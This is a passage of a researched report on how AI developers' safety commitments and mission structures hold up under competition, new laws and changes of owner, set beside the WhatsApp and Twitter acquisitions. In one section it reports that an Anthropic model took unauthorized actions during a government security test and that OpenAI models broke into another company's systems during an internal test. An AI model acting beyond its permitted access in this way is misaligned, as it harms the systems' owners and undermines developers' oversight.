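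Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite and then warmed to it. They never thought a pause was likely, given the exception for careless competitors, and they prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would have argued its way around. But they think the pause commitment had an advantage that the new policy lacks, because releasing a model in defiance of it would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, and publishing a report that admits high risk won't have the same effect. They add that Anthropic could have promised things that depend on nobody else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most powerful models.

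### Other companies

Williams and Freund worried that competitors would treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that four leading developers had weakened their commitments to pause. Anthropic can't have started all of this, because OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Once several companies have such clauses, a single careless developer can give all of them a reason to relax their requirements.

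The RSP was at least far more specific than the White House pledges that Wang and colleagues scored, so critics could say exactly what Anthropic had withdrawn.

### Delays that no rule required

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. AI companies have slowed down several times since then.

In late July 2026 Anthropic reported two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during a British government security test. The company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI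 had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. He called the decision proactive. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes him on two earlier decisions, to hold back the general release of new models until the company's misuse filters improved and to limit employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

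These delays count against the view that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that shares in Anthropic, which had just gone public, rose about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's share price proves little, but investors apparently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic justified version 3.0 on the assumption that stopping alone would be very damaging, which may be true of a year's pause but not of a month's.

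A company that chooses to delay can choose not to next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs pacing that is predictable and verifiable, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei's proposals show how much less a company will do alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to slow development. He suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor, while Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. In April he had found more hope in stands a company takes on the spot, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the Pentagon,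 than in promises to take one later.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Two American states have given these documents some legal force. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has catastrophic abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages models that only its own staff use.

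The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, each fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more than the fine, because they raise the chance that outsiders learn of a breach.

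SB 53 lets the company rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Suppose that following a framework would mean a delay costing $100 million. Weakening the framework would be cheaper for a company than ignoring it, because ignoring it risks a lawsuit and a fine, while weakening it brings little more than the embarrassment of explaining the change in public.

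If SB 53 had governed the RSP, version 3.0 would have complied easily, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the first day. Anthropic's own rule on notice is stricter than the state's, which appears to let a company apply a weaker framework for up to 30 days before publishing it. But Anthropic meets the state requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP therefore wouldn't by itself be a failure to follow that framework, though lying about the breach might still violate the law.

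New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company couldn't have escaped that ban by editing its own policy. The governor negotiated the ban away before the law was final.

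## User protections after a sale: WhatsApp and Twitter

Anthropic's leaders rewrote a promise they had made themselves. After a sale, the people in charge may never have made the promise, and they may have paid billions for a company that would make more money from its users without it. Few AI developers are old enough to show what happens to promises in the years after a sale, but two internet companies are. Facebook, now Meta, bought the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014, and Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. Facebook broke with WhatsApp's promises about data almost two years after its purchase closed, while Musk replaced one of Twitter's main protections within two weeks of his.

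### What WhatsApp's founder promised

When Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion, users worried about their privacy. WhatsApp carried no advertising and collected little personal data, while Facebook made nearly all its money from targeted advertising. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, responded on March 17 in a post titled *Setting the record straight*. He wrote that he grew up in the Soviet Union, where his mother avoided certain subjects on the phone in case the KGB was listening. He said WhatsApp didn't collect birthdays, home addresses or locations, and "we really have no plans to change that". He also said he would never have agreed to the deal if it meant changing the company's values.

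Koum may have been sincere, but "no plans" described only his intentions at the time. WhatsApp's privacy policy was firmer. According to Mondaq's *FTC Requires Companies to Honor Privacy Policies of Acquired Companies*, it ruled out using people's information for advertising, or selling it for marketing, without their consent. While the deal was pending, both companies had good reasons to repeat such assurances, because users could leave and regulators could still object. Those reasons were much weaker once Facebook owned WhatsApp. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the reasons for keeping a commitment also weaken after it is made.

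### Why the promise still applied to the new owner

Privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On April 10, 2014, Jessica Rich, the agency's director of consumer protection, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its promises whoever owned it. If it didn't, both could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. As the FTC summarized the letter, the companies needed people's affirmative consent before making material changes to how they used data they already held. For data collected in the future, Rich only recommended giving people a chance to opt out.

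The distinction between old and new data goes back to Gateway Learning, which sold the children's reading program "Hooked on Phonics" on its website. The site's privacy policy said that the company didn't sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On June 20, without telling anyone, it posted a new policy that allowed this, and it kept renting the information it had collected under the old one. It stopped around July 1, having earned $4,608 from the rentals.

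The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004) used two legal theories, the simpler of which was deception. Gateway rented the data after saying it wouldn't, and it failed to notify customers of changes as it had promised.

Deception doesn't cover everything that happened after June 20, because by then the posted policy disclosed the renting. For that period the FTC argued unfairness. Howard Beales, who ran consumer protection at the FTC at the time, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition and that consumers can't reasonably avoid. The injury here was only junk mail and telemarketing calls, but the parents couldn't avoid it because they had already handed over their details when the new policy appeared.

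The rule removes much of a company's temptation to break its promises to users later, because the company can't collect data under a generous policy and then rewrite the policy to profit from that data.

Gateway settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the argument. According to the FTC's announcement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 and agreed to get opt-in consent before sharing the older data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but breaking a settlement order can bring penalties.

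Facebook was already under such an order. EPIC, a privacy group, had complained in 2009 about changes to users' privacy settings, and Facebook settled the resulting case in 2011. The order required Facebook to get express consent before sharing nonpublic information in a way that "materially exceeds any privacy setting", as Klein Moynihan's *FTC Reminds WhatsApp That It Must Stand By Privacy Policy Promises* quotes it. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

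### What happened to WhatsApp's data

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share data with Facebook, including phone numbers that Facebook could link to its own users. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the use of their data for advertising. For data WhatsApp already held, Rich's letter had called for users to opt in instead. Within days, EPIC and another group filed a complaint, EPIC's *In re* (2016). The FTC never brought a case over the change. In the exit-cost formula, p was 1 because the change was public, and q turned out to be zero, even though the FTC had put its position in writing two years earlier.

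The Delhi High Court went further in September 2016, barring WhatsApp from sharing information it had collected up to September 25, when the new terms took effect in India. The order matched the rule in Gateway, though it came from a different legal system.

The European Union fined Facebook on a narrower basis, for misleading its regulator. During the 2014 merger review, Facebook twice told the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. In May 2017, the Commission announced its finding that this had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known it (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The fine was well under 1 percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, and the Commission did not rule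 on the broken promise to users.

The merger approval stood. In 2014 the Commission had also concluded that competition would survive even if Facebook could match the accounts. Its review assessed the merger's effect on competition, so users could not rely on it to protect WhatsApp's privacy promises.

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept new terms by February 8 or lose access. The terms mostly concerned messages to businesses, but outside Europe they offered no way to refuse data sharing with Facebook. Millions of people downloaded the rival apps Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and then dropped the threat to cut people off, but kept the terms. A German regulator banned Facebook for three months from using the data, and Turkey's competition authority later fined the company.

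India's competition authority took the strongest action. In November 2024 it fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees (about $25 million) and barred WhatsApp from sharing data for advertising for five years. A year later, an appeals tribunal upheld the fine but struck down the ban.

The reasoning in the Indian case matters for other companies. The new terms were public and applied to the future, which Gateway's rule generally allows. The authority objected that WhatsApp was dominant and that its take-it-or-leave-it terms gave people no real choice, since they can't switch messaging apps unless their contacts do too.

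### Why encryption survived

WhatsApp added one of its strongest user protections after Facebook bought it. In April 2016, four months before the data sharing announcement, it finished rolling out end-to-end encryption, which Koum's post hadn't promised. Messages are still encrypted this way, so only the sender's and the recipient's devices have the keys to read them.

No law requires WhatsApp to keep end-to-end encryption, and several governments would welcome its removal. Meta could remove it with an app update, but probably hasn't because doing so would hurt the company a lot and bring in fairly little revenue. Meta can target ads well enough with phone numbers, contacts and dealings with businesses, without reading messages. Removing encryption secretly would be risky because the app runs on users' own phones, where security researchers can take it apart. Anyone would also understand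 the headline "WhatsApp can now read your messages", unlike an account of matched phone numbers. Meta has built its marketing around encryption, and in 2024 WhatsApp's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that it would leave India if forced to break it.

WhatsApp's encryption is provider-set protection at its best. It has lasted a decade because it happens to suit the owner's interests, and it extends only as far as those interests do. It ordinarily doesn't cover what people type to Meta's chatbot inside the app, because Meta's servers have to read a question to answer it.

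### Twitter's first six months

Musk completed his purchase in the last days of October 2022. The days in the table count from October 28.

| Date | Day | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2022 | 7 | Twitter laid off about half its 7,500 employees, including some safety staff |
| November 9 | 12 | The blue checkmark, until then a sign of checked identity, went on sale |
| November 23 | 26 | Twitter stopped enforcing its rules against COVID misinformation |
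| December 12 | 45 | Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council of about 100 outside groups |
| March 30, 2023 | 153 | Twitter announced paid plans for data access, with no free plan suited to research |
| April 2023 | about 160 | Twitter removed an explicit rule against deliberately misgendering transgender people |

Early on, Twitter cut the staff who would have objected to the other changes or enforced the old rules. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety workforce by about 30 percent, and the engineers within it by about 80 percent. Twitter dissolved its advisory council by email shortly before a scheduled meeting. It announced the COVID policy change only by adding a line to a page on its website, which reporters noticed several days later.

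American law required none of these protections. Twitter's main legal constraint was an FTC order from May 2022, when the company paid $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had supplied to secure their accounts. The order required Twitter to run a privacy and security program, and it stayed in force after the sale. That November, the officers responsible for privacy, security and compliance all resigned. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told a congressional committee chairman in 2024 that Musk had ordered staff to give outside writers full access to Twitter's systems, and that security employees had limited that access. Those employees had to choose between the new owner's instructions and an earlier commitment that was legally binding. Anthropic's staff wouldn't have a legal order to rely on if a new owner rewrote the RSP.

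### The checkmark and the research data

*Commission Decision* (2025), the European Commission's ruling against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the fullest history of the checkmark. From 2009, Twitter gave the badge to well-known people and organizations after confirming who they were. On November 9, 2022, it began selling the badge to anyone for $7.99 a month. Impostors promptly posed as Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, and Twitter suspended sales two days after they began. It resumed them on December 12, requiring a phone number and an account at least 90 days old. In March 2023, it announced that people who had passed the old checks would lose their badges unless they paid.

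X kept nearly the same badge design and a pop-up stating "This account is verified". X said every application got human review "to a varying degree". The Commission calculated from the number of reviewers and applications that each review took no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average.

The DSA bans interfaces that deceive people, but it doesn't oblige platforms to verify anyone, as the Polish regulator UKE pointed out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). So X could comply by changing the label. By July 2026 the checkmark marked "premium" users instead of "verified" ones, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Users are no longer misled about what the badge means, but they haven't regained the protection it used to represent.

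Researchers have a stronger claim, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right to a platform's public data. Twitter used to let academics download about 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023 it began charging $5,000 a month for a tenth of that, and at least $42,000 a month for full-scale access. Between April and November, more than a hundred research projects stopped or never started. Buying access later couldn't fully repair these projects, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

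The DSA began to apply to X on August 28, 2023. At first X offered researchers only its commercial plans and a general email address that it hadn't advertised for the purpose. It launched an application form on November 9, four weeks after the Commission had asked about researcher access. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that X approved nobody before January 26, 2024, and had rejected 95.8 percent of applications by May. It rejected some applicants solely because they worked outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it.

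The Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, more than three years after the checkmark went on sale. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks this down into €45 million for the checkmark, €40 million for researcher access and €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements. The checkmark part, about $51 million, is what fewer than 180,000 subscribers would pay over three years at $7.99 a month, so X could easily treat it as a business expense.

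The decision holds Musk personally liable along with three of his companies, so a new owner can't leave the liability with a subsidiary. It gave X 60 working days to propose a fix for the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other violations (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access and stop banning them from collecting public posts automatically. The national regulators' board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until about January 2027 to carry out the plan, nearly four years after it withdrew free access.

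X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A company as prominent as X can get its own government to argue against another government's law, but few owners of small chatbot companies could expect the same help.

### Five questions about four protections

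| | WhatsApp's data promise | WhatsApp's encryption | Twitter's identity checks | Twitter's researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could reverse it? | Facebook | Meta | Musk | Musk, until the DSA applied |
| How fast? | 29 months after Koum's post | One app update | 12 days | Five months |
| Who would notice? | Anyone who read the new terms or the news | Researchers who inspect the app | Everybody, within hours | The researchers who lost access |
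| Who could object, and with what? | Regulators and courts, with patchy powers | Users, by leaving | Victims of impostors, by complaining; later the Commission, over the label | The Commission, with fines |
| What did reversal cost? | €110 million in the EU and about $25 million in India, plus smaller penalties | Probably too much to try | €45 million and some chaos | €40 million and an order to restore access |

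Only the researchers have an enforceable right to get the protection itself back, because EU law requires X to provide it as well as to be truthful about it.

### If an AI provider's new owner drops a promise

If a chatbot company promises never to use conversations for advertising and its buyer posts new terms that allow it, the buyer would need consent under the FTC's doctrine to use old conversations, just as the original company would have without a sale. It could generally use new conversations after giving notice. This distinction would protect chatbot users better than it protected WhatsApp's. A WhatsApp user who opens the app after the change arguably supplies the same phone number again, but someone who told a chatbot about a miscarriage before the change doesn't have to repeat it afterward, so the buyer would still need consent to use that conversation.

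Consent is harder to apply to training, because once a conversation has shaped a model's weights, it is too late to ask permission. The FTC can respond by requiring deletion, as it did in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the models it had built from users' pictures. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit training on users' data could be unfair or deceptive.

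A deception claim could also cover a promise about how the model behaves. If a provider's website says that its chatbot directs suicidal users to a crisis line, and a new owner removes that behavior but leaves the page up, the statement becomes false on a matter users plainly care about. The incomplete prompts that xAI published for Grok raise a similar question. A regulator can also demand internal records, which, unlike endpoint monitoring, would show what the company changed and why. Much depends on the wording, though, because a statement of aims, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* or Anthropic's roadmap, is difficult to prove false.

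Even if the FTC has been unwilling to bring such cases since 2025, states have their own consumer protection laws. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found Facebook liable for deceiving users about its privacy protections, the Associated Press reported.

The doctrine mostly fails against an owner who deletes the promise from the website, announces the deletion, and changes the model a day later. Nothing on the site is then false, and if the promise concerned only how the chatbot behaves, the company isn't misusing data it collected earlier. Someone could still argue that the change is unfair because a frightened 14-year-old doesn't read release notes and so can't avoid the harm. The company would reply that it gave notice and that other chatbots are available. That reply would be stronger than it was for WhatsApp in India, because people can change chatbots without persuading their friends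 to move too.

People also rely on promises in ways the old rules don't cover. GPT-4o's admirers had come to depend on its manner, and some people had joined Anthropic partly because of its pledge to pause. The Gateway rule protects data such as a phone number someone handed over in 2003, but it wouldn't have helped either group.

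## Company structures meant to protect a mission: OpenAI and Anthropic

Facebook could drop WhatsApp's promises because it had bought all of WhatsApp's shares and the votes that came with them. To prevent this, a founder can write a mission into the company's charter, the document that creates the company and defines its shareholders' rights, and give some of the votes to a body that no buyer can purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a version of this structure. OpenAI's structure failed its main test in 2023 and changed a great deal in 2025. Anthropic's took its present form only in November 2026, when the company listed on the stock market.

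### How a charter can bind the next owner

Shareholders have only the rights that the charter attaches to their shares, so a promise in the charter can bind investors who never made it. Promises made elsewhere usually don't bind them. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto had no legal force, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

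In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, changing a charter normally requires the board of directors to propose an amendment and shareholders with a majority of the votes to approve it. A buyer with more than half the votes can elect a friendly board and complete both steps, so it could soon remove a mission clause that had no other protection. To prevent this, the charter has to require approval from someone else whose vote the buyer can't buy.

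Even a well-designed charter governs only the company. Employees can still leave for a competitor, and investors can refuse to put in more money.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and couldn't distribute profits. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted AI to benefit everybody. Donations fell far short of computing costs, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

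OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary, and the directors' duty was to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote on who ran the company. On paper, this was unusually strong protection against investor control.

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

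The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but their opponents defeated them without amending the charter or winning a lawsuit. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have kept control of a company with almost no employees.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the firing. The directors also explained their decision badly, and staff might have reacted differently if the board had stopped a particular dangerous model and told them why. But any board that tries to stop a model will need the support of employees, most of whom own a stake in the company.

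### The 2025 conversion and its conditions

Investors still wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns. In the funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank could cut its contribution by as much as $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have turned the nonprofit into a wealthy charity with a large shareholding and little say over the business. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue a nonprofit that gives up its assets too cheaply or abandons its purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

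OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, the cap on returns disappeared, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. In return for not objecting, the two attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company.
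- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider the mission and leave shareholders' returns out of it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the commercial board.
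- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks this structure protects the mission better than the earlier plan would have, but she has doubts about the directors. Many of them sit on both boards, and she says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also benefits directly from OpenAI's growth because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. In September 2026 it added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director. He is not on the commercial board but attends its meetings without a vote.

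Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each new model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes. Outsiders will have trouble finding out how often the committee asks for changes because, as Aprill notes, companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed.

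### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, arguing that because he had donated to a nonprofit, it held the money in a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use a gift for the purpose the donor intended. Musk was not a neutral defender of that purpose, since he also owned a competitor, xAI.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California refused to block OpenAI's conversion while Musk's lawsuit went on. In May 2026, the court dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late. The deadline for suing generally starts to run once a person knows, or should know, about the wrong. Musk had known about OpenAI's commercial plans for years, and OpenAI had published 2017 emails in which he himself discussed a for-profit company.

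The court therefore never decided whether the conversion breached a charitable trust. The attorneys general had negotiated instead of testing the question in court. This leaves no ruling against another nonprofit that wants to convert, only the conditions that two states accepted in this case.

Deadlines for suing are a particular problem when a company changes in stages. In 2019 OpenAI still had the profit cap and the nonprofit's control, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show any harm. By 2025 the harm was easier to argue, but a court could find that the donor should have sued years earlier.

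### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general oversees its mission in that way. It started as a public benefit corporation and added a second layer of protection in 2023, when it amended its charter at the end of a fundraising round to create a new class of stock, Class T, for a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors the right incentives when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

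The trust gained its power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to elect a growing number of directors. One milestone in the older charter, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was a finding by the board that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, the month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

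The trust is meant to have five members, and four were serving in autumn 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors.

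| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing or removing three of the seven directors | The trust alone |
| Electing or removing a fourth | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
| Electing the other three | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders control |
| Appointing trustees | A majority of the current trustees, after notice to the nominating committee |
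| Approving a merger or other general shareholder matter | Shareholders; the trust has no vote |
| Training, releasing and pricing models | Executives, under the board's supervision |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors. The word "generally" matters because of the fourth seat. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates this director, who could break a tie, but can't appoint or remove them without the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Stock exchange rules normally call for independent directors to handle nominations, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic, in which one holder has more than half the votes.

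The trust has a board majority only while the seventh director agrees with it. Suppose the trustees decide that the chief executive is taking reckless risks and should go. They can replace three directors with people who agree, but the three whom the founders elected would presumably vote no, which leaves the decision to the seventh. If that director sides with the chief executive, the trustees can't force the removal, because the founders' committee can refuse a replacement for the seventh director.

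An empty seat can have the same effect. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected in 2024, left the board in May 2026. Shareholders had elected three of the six remaining directors.

Under Anthropic's filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, and they can change who sits on the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go through the effort of removing them and might not be able to remove a majority. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions about releasing a dangerous model to go to the board.

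### One share with 50.1 percent of the votes

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a new arrangement in which a company owned by seven co-founders would hold a single Class F share. The share would carry 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits, and issuing more stock would not dilute its vote. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

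A majority of the seven decides how the share votes, so four people are enough (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as ordinary shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave.

The public bought Class A shares, which together have the other 49.9 percent of the vote. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that investors had bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, roughly 7 percent of the company. Zinner puts the stakes of the largest corporate investors, Amazon and Google, at 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters.

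The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up around a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away most of that stake, but they would keep control because the Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent regardless. Even a buyer with unlimited money couldn't buy control of Anthropic, as Musk did with Twitter, unless at least four founders agreed or the Class F share had lapsed.

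### What it takes to overrule the trust

The usual answer is 85 percent of the votes. That figure comes from the charter Anthropic had as a private company, and the listing brought a new charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the old rule, which offered two routes for changing the trust's rights. One was the approval of 85 percent of the general voting power, leaving out the trust's own share. The other required separate approval from three groups:

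1. holders of 75 percent of the founders' shares
2. holders of half of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors had bought in 2021
3. holders of 75 percent of the remaining preferred stock with votes

Either way, the founders couldn't do it without outside investors.

If the 85 percent rule applied to the new share structure, the founders would need another 34.9 points on top of the 50.1 their share supplies. Class A shareholders have 49.9 points in total, so the founders would need about 70 percent of the Class A vote (34.9 ÷ 49.9), some of which they own themselves. Opponents could block the change with a little over 30 percent of Class A. Employees almost certainly don't own enough ordinary shares to get the founders to 70 percent on their own.

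Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new arrangement differently, concluding that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust without anyone else's agreement. That can hardly be the old 85 percent test. The likely explanation is another new class of stock, Class E, which Anthropic is issuing to employees other than the co-founders and which votes only on certain limited matters. If changing the trust is one of those matters, the override takes four founders plus whatever share of the staff the charter specifies. This fits Stokel-Walker's description of changes to the structure as very hard and requiring agreement from several parties, though founders and employees of the same company are not very independent of each other.

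On this reading, the listing moved the veto from investors to staff. There is a decent case for that, because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission, whereas a pension fund would probably vote for higher profits. But the founders and employees would also be the most upset if the trust fired their chief executive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to reverse such a decision in 2023, while Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust by vote, which is quicker and does less damage to the company.

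### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's commercial company. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct.

Public benefit corporation status mostly gives directors permission to consider more than shareholders' financial return. Gadinis illustrates this with the sale of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so Twitter's directors would have violated their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take such a worry into account. If they delay a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, the same freedom protects them when a shareholder complains about lost revenue.

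The law gives people little power to make directors take the mission seriously. Directors owe no duty to the people the mission is supposed to benefit, so a user can't sue them for failing to balance it properly against other interests. Only shareholders can sue over this, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Without the lower threshold for listed companies, a plaintiff would need roughly $28 billion worth.

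A shareholder who gets to court is still at a disadvantage. The directors win if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person could approve. Delaware amended the law in 2020 so that, unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the required interests doesn't by itself count as bad faith. That usually spares directors from paying damages personally. They also have to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law lets them choose how to measure it.

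The 2020 amendment also made it easier for a company to give up public benefit status. This used to require two thirds of the votes. Now it requires a proposal by the board and a simple majority, unless the company's charter requires more. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so under the old rule they would have needed another 16.6 points, about a third of the Class A vote. Under the current default, they need no other shareholder's vote once the board has proposed the change.

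But the board would have to propose the amendment first, and the trust elects most of the board. If the trust's three secure directors refused, the seventh director's vote would decide. OpenAI is better protected here because the foundation picks every director of the commercial company, and any director who started an amendment would risk removal.

Investors have little experience with company structures meant to protect a mission. The listed public benefit corporations that Ortutay names are an eyewear company, an insurer and a software developer. All are much smaller than Anthropic, and none has had to choose between its purpose and hundreds of billions of dollars.

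### Protecting the mission or the people in charge

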